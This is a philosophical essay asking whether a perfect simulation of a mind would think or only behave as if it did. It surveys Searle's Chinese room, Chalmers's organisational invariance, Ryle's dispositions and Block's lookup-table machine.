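# Would a perfect simulation of a mind have its powers of thought, or only its outward behaviour?

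## What it means to simulate a mind perfectly

A simulation of a mind is a process, in practice a running computer program, whose states people interpret as representing the states of a mind. It changes in step with that mind. Philosophers have argued about such simulations in earnest since 1980, when John Searle claimed that a computer could converse flawlessly in Chinese without understanding any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* surveys the long debate that followed. Most participants agree that a good enough simulation would behave like a thinker, but they dispute whether it would think and whether it would have any experience.

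A program that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet. A program that simulates a chess player finds legal moves, sets traps and beats people, and most of those people would say they had lost a game of chess. A third program simulates a mathematician and prints valid proofs. A proof is valid whoever or whatever wrote it, so the proofs don't show whether the program reasoned its way to them as the mathematician would have. Some people think the program only simulates reasoning, just as the first only simulates a storm, while others think it really reasons, just as the second really plays chess.

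Neither comparison settles much. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the simulated rainstorm in his case against conscious computers. Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* replies that the analogy rightly warns against equating a model with its target but gives no reason, by itself, to think that computers cannot be conscious. The chess case looks stronger, because playing chess seems to depend only on which moves a system picks, not on what it is made of. Walking may be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether robots walk or only simulate walking, and reports the philosopher David Chalmers's principle that a simulation of a thing is another instance of it when being that kind of thing depends only on functional organisation. But the philosopher Fred Dretske's view of adding machines raises a doubt even about chess. He held that the machines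 do not literally add, and that people add using them as tools. By the same reasoning, a chess program does not itself play chess but is a tool that people use to play it.

### Powers of thought, behaviour and experience

Suppose the mathematician spends forty years on prime numbers and nobody ever asks her about knots. Given a diagram and a free week, she could still work out whether a particular tangle comes undone. She has this ability along with everything else she could infer, understand or work out, including in situations that never arise. Philosophers have no settled name for all these abilities together, so this report uses the term "logical potential".

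Her outward behaviour is much narrower, consisting only of what she actually says, writes and does. A film of her lectures reproduces some of that behaviour but has no logical potential, so it cannot answer questions.

Phenomenal consciousness is different again. It means experience, or there being something it is like to be her. She presumably has none in dreamless sleep, though she still knows how to prove things. A newborn with colic feels pain but cannot prove anything.

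Whether a perfect simulation would have her powers of thought is several questions. The simulation might reproduce what she did, or what she would have done in reply to anything anyone could have asked. It might reason as she does, rather than reach the same sentences by another route. It might also have experiences. A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the next without further argument. The word "understand" in the account of logical potential causes much of the difficulty. We can at least begin to test what a system can work out by looking at its answers, but Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding.

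### Simulation, implementation, realisation and duplication

The statement "a simulation is not the real thing" can deny any of four relations, which Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They write about consciousness, but their definitions apply to any mental capacity.

External simulation is the loosest kind of simulation. One system externally simulates another when an observer interprets the first system's states, variables and outputs as representing those of the second. For example, a climate model simulates a storm because meteorologists read its numbers as pressures, temperatures and wind speeds. The simulation depends on this interpretation, so under a different encoding scheme the same electronic activity could represent something else or nothing.

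Implementation requires more of the machine. A physical system implements a computation when its states correspond to the computation's states and change as the computation's rules specify, for every input the rules cover. A pocket calculator implements addition because its circuits would reach the state for the correct sum whichever two numbers someone entered. Someone could match a candle's flickers, after the fact, to the steps of one long sum, but the candle does not implement addition, because that match would not hold for other sums.

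Kanai and Ma also require each group of physical states that counts as one computational state to be a real causal division in the system, rather than a grouping that an observer chose. They call an implementation that meets this condition an "intrinsic realisation" (realisation, for short). A memory cell realises a binary digit because its high and low voltages drive the next component differently, whatever an engineer calls them. Ma and Kanai (2026) give the example of a transistor in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. The label "1" is a convention, and engineers also choose the threshold above which a voltage counts as high. But once they have fixed the threshold, the device determines whether a given voltage opens the gate.

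The difference between implementation and realisation is smaller than it first looks. Kanai and Ma illustrate it with an observer who codes a system's rich internal states so cleverly that the code tracks a computation on every relevant input. If the system is disturbed, they say, the coded states need not behave like states of the computation. But their definition of implementation already covers disturbances as well as inputs, so the example works only for disturbances that the computation's own rules leave out. The idea behind the distinction still holds, because a pattern that exists only in an observer's coding scheme seems a poor candidate for a thought.

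A physical duplicate shares the original's organisation and its relevant physical properties and causal processes. A brain grown from living neurons, with the same connections as the original, would be one. How much of the physics counts as relevant is disputed, and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* says it depends on which scientific model of the target is being used. A functional duplicate needs only parts that play the same causal roles as the original's, whatever they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises artificial hearts as a hard case, since they could be described as simulated hearts or as hearts made of a different material. They do move blood, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain.

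One machine can stand in several of these relations at once. A program may simulate a brain, because neuroscientists read its arrays of numbers as membrane potentials and synaptic weights, and the computer that runs it may or may not also realise the organisation that makes the brain a mind. The word "simulation" leaves that open, which is Kanai and Ma's main complaint about the comparison with water. Simulated water can hold up a virtual swimmer and dissolve virtual salt while the computer stays dry. The computer's dryness shows that it does not duplicate water, but does not settle whether it realises any of water's causal roles. In the case of minds, the dispute is about whether the computer realises the mind's causal roles.

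### What "perfect" could mean

The word "perfect" is also ambiguous. People use it for at least four kinds of match between a simulation and a mind, and each requires a very different machine.

The easiest standard for a perfect simulation to meet is matching the mind's actual behaviour. A device that stores one game of chess and plays back the winner's moves matches the winner exactly, as long as the opponent repeats the loser's moves. Kanai and Ma call such a device a trace player. The first unexpected input reveals that it is only playing back stored moves.

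A far more demanding standard is the same complete input-output behaviour, which requires the copy to respond as the original would to every possible sequence of inputs. In principle, a copy could meet this standard without working anything out, by using a lookup table that stores a ready-made output for every possible input history. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), imagines a table of one person's responses in every interaction of up to five minutes, and notes that it could not fit in the observable universe. Five minutes of fast typing produces about 1,500 characters, so a keyboard with 30 keys allows 30^1500 different messages, or about 10^2215. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

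Someone who finds the lookup table disappointing probably wants the copy to have the same internal causal organisation as the original. The two must then match part by part, including in what happens when a part is disturbed. Suppose the mathematician proves a lemma at breakfast and relies on it all afternoon. If she then loses her memory of the lemma, her proof stalls at a particular line. In a copy with the same organisation, some component plays the role of that memory, and tampering with it stalls the proof at the same line. The lookup table has no such component. Someone could change its entries one at a time until it gave the outputs of a mathematician who had forgotten the lemma, but no single change would affect the rest of the afternoon as losing the memory does.

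The last kind of perfect simulation has the same physics as the original. Aaronson asks how much detail a machine on Mars would need to rebuild a person from a scan. It might need only the connections between neurons and the strength of each synapse, or also what happens inside the neurons, or everything down to the quantum state. If it needed the quantum state, the duplicate could replace the person but not exist alongside her, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and quantum teleportation, which can move such a state, destroys the original. Aaronson treats it as an open question whether a duplicate would need this much detail. He notes that programmers can already copy a program, rerun it or move it to another machine, but that nobody knows how to do any of this with a brain.

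Aaronson sees no compelling reason to doubt that a computer could simulate the laws of physics to any desired precision. If so, a program could follow every particle in the mathematician's head. That detail would not make it her physical duplicate, just as following every droplet in a storm would not make a storm model wet. The program would very likely match her complete input-output behaviour. It is much less clear whether the computer running it would share her causal organisation, and several theories of consciousness in this debate differ on that point.

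A copy that meets a stricter one of these standards usually meets all the looser ones, but chance can create exceptions. If brains are noisy, two physical duplicates may answer the same question differently, and a recording will then match the original's actual words better than her own duplicate does. For noisy systems, "the same behaviour" therefore has to mean the same probability of each response. Aaronson also states the test for a perfect predictor in terms of probabilities, using the example of a program that draws academic papers from the same distribution as their author.

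Requiring exactly the same organisation would also be too strict, since no two physical systems agree in every detail. Kanai and Ma therefore allow differences too small to change how the system responds to inputs and disturbances at the relevant scale. They add that the comparison would have to include tiny physical differences if these turned out to make large differences to experience. They leave open which scale is relevant.

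### Functionalism

Which kind of match matters depends on what makes something a mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage typically causes, and that a creature locates somewhere in its body and wants to be rid of. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether or not it has nerves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with two older ones. Behaviourists look only at a creature's inputs and outputs. Functionalists care about the causal processes in between, so they can agree with Searle that passing for human in conversation is not enough to prove that something has a mind. Identity theorists equate pain with a particular kind of nerve firing, so a creature without such nerves could not feel pain.

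Computational functionalism is the more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, including experience. It therefore depends largely on what counts as carrying out a computation. In the early form that Ma and Kanai trace to Hilary Putnam's work of 1967, a psychological state was a position in an abstract table of transitions, and any system that fitted the table had the state. They think this is too weak because it does not specify the internal mechanism, how the process unfolds in time, or the scale at which a system's causes operate. In their own version, consciousness depends on realisation, since external simulation is not enough and duplication is unnecessary. Their thesis is that if experience depends on causal organisation of this kind, then whatever realises the organisation has the experience. They concede that this follows almost directly from their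 definitions. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition is true, which they do not try to prove, and they do not claim that any existing computer qualifies.

Opponents of simulated minds object for different reasons. Searle denied that running any program could suffice for understanding, and tied the mind to causal powers of the brain. Seth points to metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves, while proponents of integrated information theory hold that a computer could match a brain's function completely and still lack its experience, because its physical causal structure would be wrong. Putnam, who turned against his own computational theory of mind, argued that under a suitable mapping every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, so even a rock would run the right computation. The physicist Roger Penrose doubts that a computer could simulate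 a mathematician at all, since he thinks mathematical understanding does not follow an algorithm. Aaronson finds Penrose's arguments unconvincing but admires him for naming a physical difference between brains and computers. Chalmers, on the other side, holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. What anyone would owe to a simulated person who begged not to be switched off depends on who is right, as does whether a person scanned on Earth and rebuilt on Mars would have made the journey or died at the start of it.

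## The argument that a simulation never has what it simulates

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, readers infer that he did not eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer, using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it for every possible program, including one whose answers nobody could tell from a person's.

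Towards the end of the paper he asks why anyone would expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. In steps, his argument is:

1. Simulating something takes only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other.
2. A computer can do this for a fire or a rainstorm without burning or wetting anything.
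3. Understanding, love and pain are no different from fires and rainstorms in this respect.
4. So a computer can simulate understanding, love or pain without having any.

Searle also points out that simulated lactation produces no milk and simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar. He expects intentionality to depend on biochemistry just as lactation and photosynthesis do. Intentionality is the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. Later writers usually add digestion to the list. Searle himself mentions the stomach for a different purpose, remarking that one could describe it as processing information even though it understands nothing.

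Searle's examples of simulated fires and storms give no reason by themselves to think that simulated understanding isn't real understanding. He needs a separate argument for that, and he looks for one in the Chinese room.

### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back when he receives others, going by their shapes alone. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. But Searle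 could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

Many critics, among them Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, replied that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and scrap paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the philosopher David Cole, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines people asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, since his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is not evidence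 that no one does.

A rulebook of this kind needs to match only a speaker's answers, so a critic could object that it lacks the speaker's inner workings. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that would avoid this objection by simulating every neuron firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she listened to a story and answered questions about it. Such a program would be close to a perfect simulation of a mind.

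Searle first remarks that the suggestion is odd coming from supporters of strong AI. They had held that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so nobody would need to study neurons to understand thought. He then has the man in the room operate an elaborate set of water pipes instead of sorting symbols. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close, and the Chinese answers eventually come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone insists that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle has the man memorise the plumbing and carry out all the firings in his imagination. He concludes that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies the formal pattern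 of the firings and leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

The pipes are less convincing than the original room. In the room, Searle could at least report that he, the only person present, understood nothing. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the man only helps run the system, and the argument rests on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Leibniz relied on a similar feeling three centuries ago, when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that pushed one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find nothing that looked more like thought. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's reasoning to that of someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light and decides that Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light is false, when in fact a hand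 can't wave a magnet fast enough to make visible light.

The reasoning is also close to circular. Searle cites the pipes to show that the formal pattern of a brain is not enough for understanding, but his opponents dispute whether pipes with that pattern would understand. His case of the man who memorises the plumbing is meant to avoid this problem. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) answers that such a man only keeps the system's causal steps in order. On his view, any experiences would belong to the system, and the man would not share them, just as he would not share the experiences of an ant that crawled inside his skull.

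Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that Searle's setup was not running the same machine as the brain, because in the brain's kind of machine a symbol must directly cause what follows, with no man in between. If Fodor is right, the pipes are not a perfect simulation, so we cannot learn from them what a perfect simulation would lack. Searle thought this was perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met.

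### Calculators, chess players and simulated people in the rain

Some simulations have the capacities they model, although the storm examples suggest a general rule that none do. If that rule were true, Searle would not have needed the room and the pipes. But a phone running a simulation of a pocket calculator can add two numbers that a user types in. Rapaport (2005), in *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, describes a more layered case from his teaching. He and his students wrote programs for the P88, a computer that existed only on paper. A Pascal program simulated the P88, and a Macintosh ran the Pascal program. When a P88 program added two integers, it did so only in simulation, but the correct sum still appeared on the screen. Rapaport concludes that a simulated computation is a computation.

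Chess gives the same result. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that the symbols he hands back are chess moves. If this person checkmates an opponent, the opponent has lost a game of chess. Mabaquiao (2011), in *Computer Simulation of Human Thinking*, distinguishes programs that only replay a finished game from programs that play a human opponent and must respond to moves nobody knew in advance. He draws a similar distinction between mechanical hearts that only imitate a heart's movements and those that pump blood.

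One could defend the rule that a simulation never has what it simulates by denying that machines calculate at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. In 1980, however, Searle accepted that machines calculate, writing that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". He claims only that a machine may get sums right, and may even match human abilities in some field, without understanding what its symbols mean. This claim is narrower than the rule and harder to refute. If he is right, a simulated mathematician could keep her ability to reach correct answers without understanding them.

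Hofstadter questioned the storm examples themselves. According to Rapaport, he observed in 1981 that simulated hurricanes do get simulated people wet. Rapaport also points to Dennett's 1978 discussion of whether a simulated hurricane is really a hurricane. The simulated storm acts on other simulated things, just as simulated water holds up Kanai and Ma's virtual swimmer. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky similarly said that a simulated engine delivers no power in the real world but will drive a suitably simulated car down a simulated road.

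In *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, Kary and Mahner (2002) agree that a computer model of a fire should contain a model of heat, but deny that this answers the argument, because nothing gets hot. Otherwise, they argue, we could spare the planet by living on simulated food cooked over simulated fires.

The objection to Hofstadter's observation has some force. If the wetness inside a simulation is only simulated wetness, then a simulated mathematician might have only simulated thoughts, as Searle argued. Answering the objection requires a relevant difference between storms and minds. A simulated raindrop can't land on a programmer, but a simulated mathematician could tell her something true about prime numbers that she didn't know. Rapaport emphasises this difference, since people can converse with a simulated mind and come away with different beliefs. A sceptic will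 reply that only text reaches the programmer, who does all the understanding herself. To get further, the two sides need an account of which properties a simulation can share with its target, and why.

### Chalmers's sorting

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. This pattern leaves out what the parts are made of and the means by which they act on one another. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that keeps the pattern. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, swapping a neuron for a chip that responds to signals in the same way, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

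Most properties are not organisational invariants, because they depend on more than a system's causal topology. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if somebody replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter. A hurricane needs wind and air. Chalmers concludes that a simulation with the same causal topology as its target has all the target's organisational invariants and merely simulates its other properties. This conclusion applies only if the simulation really has that topology, which accurate output does not guarantee.

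This sorting explains why the computer stays dry without conceding anything about minds. It also answers Searle's charge that his opponents are secretly dualists. He thought that only people who believed the mind was independent of the brain could expect a program to produce thought when they would never expect it to produce milk. But an organisation always belongs to some physical thing, and nobody has to be a dualist to believe that a wooden chess set and a plastic one can be used to play the same game. Chalmers adds that Searle's argument blurs the difference between a program and a machine running it. A program is syntax, or symbols arranged by rules, while the running machine contains circuits and voltages that act on one another much as neurons do.

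Chalmers counts both thinking and experience as organisational invariants, but for different reasons. For belief, learning and perception, he follows the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who define such states by their causal roles. Any system with the same causal pattern then has the same states, apart from whatever the surroundings contribute. Knowing that it is raining, for example, also requires that it actually be raining. Chalmers doubts that causal roles can define experience, so there he relies on a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. Searle would reject the first argument from the start, because he holds that a belief is defined by its content and not by any formal pattern.

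In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues against Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. He says the same is true of a furnace, because heating is a dynamical property, not a computational one. Neither he nor Chalmers thinks a simulated furnace would warm a room, but they disagree about whether thinking is like heating in this respect.

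### Digestion, photosynthesis, money, music and proof

Digestion is an easier case. Chalmers imagines replacing the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal, one by one, while keeping the causal pattern. At some point digestion stops, because nothing is breaking down food or extracting energy. Kary and Mahner's proposed definition explains why. A thing digests food when it breaks the food down chemically and stores the energy in the bonds of other molecules. A computer running a flawless model of the gut does neither. Many chemical factories do both, so by this definition digestion doesn't require a stomach, and Kary and Mahner count breweries as semi-artificial digesters.

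Similarly, a program could simulate photosynthesis by following every photon and electron in a leaf, and print the exact amount of glucose the leaf would have made, without making any glucose. Searle leaves open whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could photosynthesise. If a panel of unfamiliar material turned light, water and carbon dioxide into sugar, there would be a strong case for calling the process photosynthesis, because making sugar is much of what people mean by the word.

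Money needs no particular material, and most of it already consists of entries in banks' computers. Yet a perfect simulation of a bank on somebody's laptop holds no money, even if its accounts follow all the rules of a real bank's accounts, because nobody outside the laptop accepts its balances as payment. If shops and tax offices began to accept them, the balances would become money without any change to the program. So a property that needs no particular material can still fail Chalmers's test if the test covers only the machine. It might pass if the system also included the shops, customers and courts. Some mental states may likewise depend on things outside the thinker, as Chalmers allows for knowledge and some beliefs.

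A program that computes how a piano's strings vibrate produces only numbers until someone connects a loudspeaker. It can then play a sonata, and listeners who call the piano simulated probably won't call the music simulated. Rapaport treats a performance as an implementation of a score, and a piano transcription of a symphony as another implementation of the same work. The same work can be played on different instruments, but any performance of it needs sound.

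The word "thinking" can mean either a mathematician's activity or the proof it produces. The proof is easy to reproduce, because it is valid almost regardless of what generated it. Even a lookup table could print a valid proof, though it is organised nothing like a mathematician. The argument that a simulation never has what it simulates is about the activity.

### Thinking as something brains do

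Kary and Mahner base their case on a distinction between a thing's activities, which are its own changes of state, and its tasks, which are the effects it is there to have on other things. Burning fuel is an activity of a car engine, and driving the wheels is one of its tasks. Different devices can perform the same task without sharing an activity. Kary and Mahner accept that paper and magnets have memory, if memory means keeping an identifiable trace of something. But thinking, they say, is an activity of brains. In their view, a computer that modelled everything they would ever do, and could replace them at any cocktail party and write the rest of their article, would still not be thinking. They add that if modelling a thing were enough to be that thing, Kepler would be a solar system, because he modelled one.

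The joke about Kepler does not answer Chalmers's argument, since nothing in Kepler's head or papers had the causal organisation of the planets. The main argument is stronger. The only known thinkers are animals with brains, so anyone who wants to call machines thinkers should find a feature that all thinkers share and show that it alone is essential. This demand is reasonable, but those who make it must also show that the chemistry of neurons is essential to thinking and not just present in every case so far. Chemists worked out what stomachs do, which allowed people to recognise digestion in a factory, but nobody has yet done the same for thinking.

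Mabaquiao makes a different claim, that computers directly simulate only the behaviour of thinking. He distinguishes thinking from the brain activity that produces it and the behaviour that shows it. Computationalists cannot equate thinking with brain activity or with behaviour, because they would then be identity theorists or behaviourists. He then borrows an argument from Schank, who thought that we can judge whether a system understands only by its behaviour. Even someone watching neurons fire would have to connect the firing with pain behaviour before she could say that it had to do with pain. Mabaquiao concludes that what people call simulations of human thinking reproduce only its outward signs.

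This confuses the evidence for a process with the process. A doctor may follow a patient's heartbeat only from a trace on a screen, but an artificial heart reproduces the pumping, not the trace. Similarly, the brain simulator that Berkeley and MIT researchers proposed would simulate neurons whether or not anybody read its answers. Mabaquiao's conclusion fits Turing's test, in which a judge sees only typed replies, much better than it fits the brain simulator.

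Rapaport takes nearly the opposite view. For him an implementation always involves an abstraction, a medium and the result of putting the abstraction into the medium. A gut and a computer model of a gut both implement the abstraction Digestion in different media, so he accepts that simulated digestion is a kind of digestion. He does not expect effects to pass from one medium to the other, except for information. Brains and computers both work with information, which can flow between them, so he holds that simulated cognition is cognition.

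The first part of Rapaport's claim is easy to grant, because he has stretched the word "digestion" to cover something that doesn't nourish anyone. The second part depends on the idea that thinking is information processing, which Searle had already challenged with a dilemma. If processing information includes understanding what it means, Searle argued, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, thermostats and stomachs do it too, and the resemblance between computers and minds means very little. Rapaport accepts much of this. He says he is quite willing to accept that a mind could be made of water pipes and valves, and just as willing to accept that even a chair embodies a mind under some interpretation. Most readers will probably take that as a reason to look for a stricter account of implementation.

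He is less sure about experience. He suggests that the feel of a pain may come from the medium, in our case the body, rather than from the abstraction that brains and computers might share. He also finds it plausible that anything with the right pain circuits feels something. If his first suggestion is correct, a simulation could reason exactly as the original did while its pains felt different or felt like nothing.

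### The missing premise

To reach his conclusion about perfect simulations, Searle has to replace the claim that understanding is like fire with a claim about what understanding depends on. The argument would then be that a simulation shares at most the organisation of its target, that understanding depends on something besides organisation, and that being a perfect simulation is therefore not enough for understanding. This argument is valid, and fires and storms now serve only as examples of other things that depend on more than organisation.

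Those who hold that a simulated mind would understand also need a further premise. A perfect simulation of a leaf makes no sugar, so the accuracy of a simulated mind does not by itself show that it understands anything. They have to show that organisation is all that understanding requires, and they need a separate argument that the same is true of experience.

Searle attributes understanding to the brain's biochemistry, which a simulation lacks. He allows that Martians might understand using different materials, and he calls this an empirical question, like the question of what else could photosynthesise. But botanists can test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar, and nobody has found a comparable test for understanding, apart from checking for behaviour that a perfect simulation would reproduce.

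## The difference between behaviour and ability

A soldier who hits the bull's-eye on a rifle range may be a good shot or may have been lucky, and the target looks the same either way. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that we can find out by looking at what else the soldier does, and what he would do if things were different. A skilled marksman will hit the bull's-eye again, or come close, when the wind strengthens or the target moves. He checks his breathing before he fires, and he can tell the man next to him how much to allow for the wind. None of these facts proves the skill by itself, but a modest number of them together usually leaves no reasonable doubt.

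Ryle treated skills as dispositions. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops it, because "brittle" means that it would shatter if struck. Brittle things all break in much the same way, whereas someone who knows how to shoot or argue can show it in indefinitely many ways. On this account, an ability consists largely of facts about what someone would do in situations that mostly never arise. For example, a mathematician may be able to answer questions about knots even if nobody ever asks any.

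A record of behaviour leaves out most of the facts about what someone is able to do. Ryle's parrot squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated the premises, but nobody calls it logical. One of his schoolboys gives the right answer to a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket, and another gives the same answer by working it out. A problem outside the tables they had learned would probably show the difference between the two boys at once.

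Ryle held that the boys differed in what they could and would do, and denied that the second boy's answer had a hidden mental event behind it that the first boy's lacked. If an ability is nothing more than that, a simulation that would respond as the mathematician would in every situation has her abilities, however it produces its responses. But philosophers have since found cases in which a thing would respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks.

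### Masks, finks and mimics

On the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond in the characteristic way under the right conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes this analysis to Ryle among others and describes several kinds of counterexample.

A mask stops a disposition from showing. A fragile glass packed in protective material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Likewise, a mathematician with a high fever may still have her skill even if she can't prove anything while she is ill.

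A fink changes an object's disposition at the moment it is tested. In an example by the philosopher C. B. Martin, a device attached to a dead electrical wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

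A mimic produces the response typical of a disposition without having that disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam sits within earshot and tears apart any dish he hears make that sound. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

Lewis tried to repair the analysis by saying that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would, if the thing kept it for long enough, combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property until the device acts, so Lewis's version classifies it correctly. Schlosser points out in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it handles masks less well, and proposes a further repair. For mimics, Lewis suggested that being fragile means being disposed to break through a "direct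 and standard process", which excludes breakage caused by a man with a grudge. Choi and Gundersen keep the simple analysis and say that the packed glass is disposed to break only if struck without its packing.

Someone who doubts that a simulated mind thinks can call it a mimic: it would answer every question as the mathematician would, but not by the process that makes answering a case of thinking. With the dish, the fault in the process is obvious, because the man who does the breaking is not part of the dish. A two-way radio is a similar mimic, since it gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end thinks of them. A simulated mind has no such person, so to show that it might still be a mimic, the doubter needs an example of a machine that gives all the right answers without outside help and plainly doesn't think.

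### Block's machine

Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He made this view as strong as he could. Because it refers to a capacity and not a disposition, a paralysed person, or a clever one who prefers to look stupid, still counts as intelligent. The view also seems to withstand the objection that behaviour can be faked. A good actor can fake pain, but a system that could perfectly fake intelligence in any conversation would apparently have to be intelligent.

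Block's programmers list every hour-long typed conversation two people could have in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They may give that party a personality, such as that of Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. When somebody types a first sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this for the whole hour. In a variant, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply for each thing the person might say, which avoids a great deal of repetition.

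The machine is a lookup table, and Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. But the machine would pass the kind of test Ryle proposed for the soldier. Ryle distinguished a person who applies standards from a clock that merely meets them, and explained the difference by the person's readiness to correct lapses and build on successes. The machine would appear to do both. Its choice of reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so somebody could teach it an invented word in the third minute and see it use the word correctly in the fortieth.

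Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that some ways of producing the right responses don't count as thinking, not that every thinker must work as humans do. Suppose people met Martians, traded with them, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were quite unlike human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. Computers can also do the same task in different ways. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, mention two standard procedures, bubble sort and merge sort, which both sort a list but by different steps.

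The argument needs four premises. The number of possible inputs in an hour must be finite, which is clearly true of typing. Block extends this to sight and hearing by arguing that sense organs could round off their inputs finely enough to make no difference to thought or behaviour. There must be a fact about which replies are sensible, and Block grants this to his opponents for the sake of argument. The machine must be possible in whatever sense the argument requires. Finally, the machine must lack intelligence, which Block expects readers to accept once they know how it works.

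One could object to the last premise that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" without saying so. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so they are in effect playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops admiring his chess, without changing the meaning of any word. Block adds that if a cosmic accident had produced the table machine without any programmers, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary, so copying is not quite what is wrong with it.

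Another reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not to its inner processes. The machine's behaviour does differ from a person's when the hour is up, because the table has nothing left to type. Block responds to worries about length by pointing out that people run out too. Few humans could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and none could for five hundred. He concedes that with unlimited memory, and without boredom or death, a person could probably go on for ever and the table could not. But this claim requires distinguishing a person's mechanisms for language from her memory and motives, which already involves describing how she produces her replies.

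### How large the table would be

The difference between storing answers and working them out is easiest to see in arithmetic. The essay *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world in which pocket calculators contain a table of sums for numbers up to about a hundred, which experts have typed in by hand. Many philosophers there say that the calculators only simulate addition.

A table for adding two numbers below 100 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, which would fit in a small book. For two numbers below 10^20, it needs 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40 entries. Schoolchildren add in columns instead. They start at the right, add two digits and any carry, write down one digit and move left. Two twenty-digit numbers take 20 stages, and each stage uses the same hundred sums of single digits and the same rule for carrying. With one more digit on each number, the column method needs one more stage,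 but the table must be a hundred times as large. Someone adding in columns needs only more paper to handle longer numbers, whereas somebody who can add must fill in the new entries before a larger table is useful.

The two methods also go wrong differently. If the entry for 57 + 68 is misprinted, the table gets one of its 10,000 sums wrong. Someone who adds in columns and has the wrong answer for 7 + 8 gets 199 of them wrong, because a 7 above an 8 can appear in the units, the tens or both. The column method uses the same piece of knowledge in many sums, whereas the table stores each answer separately.

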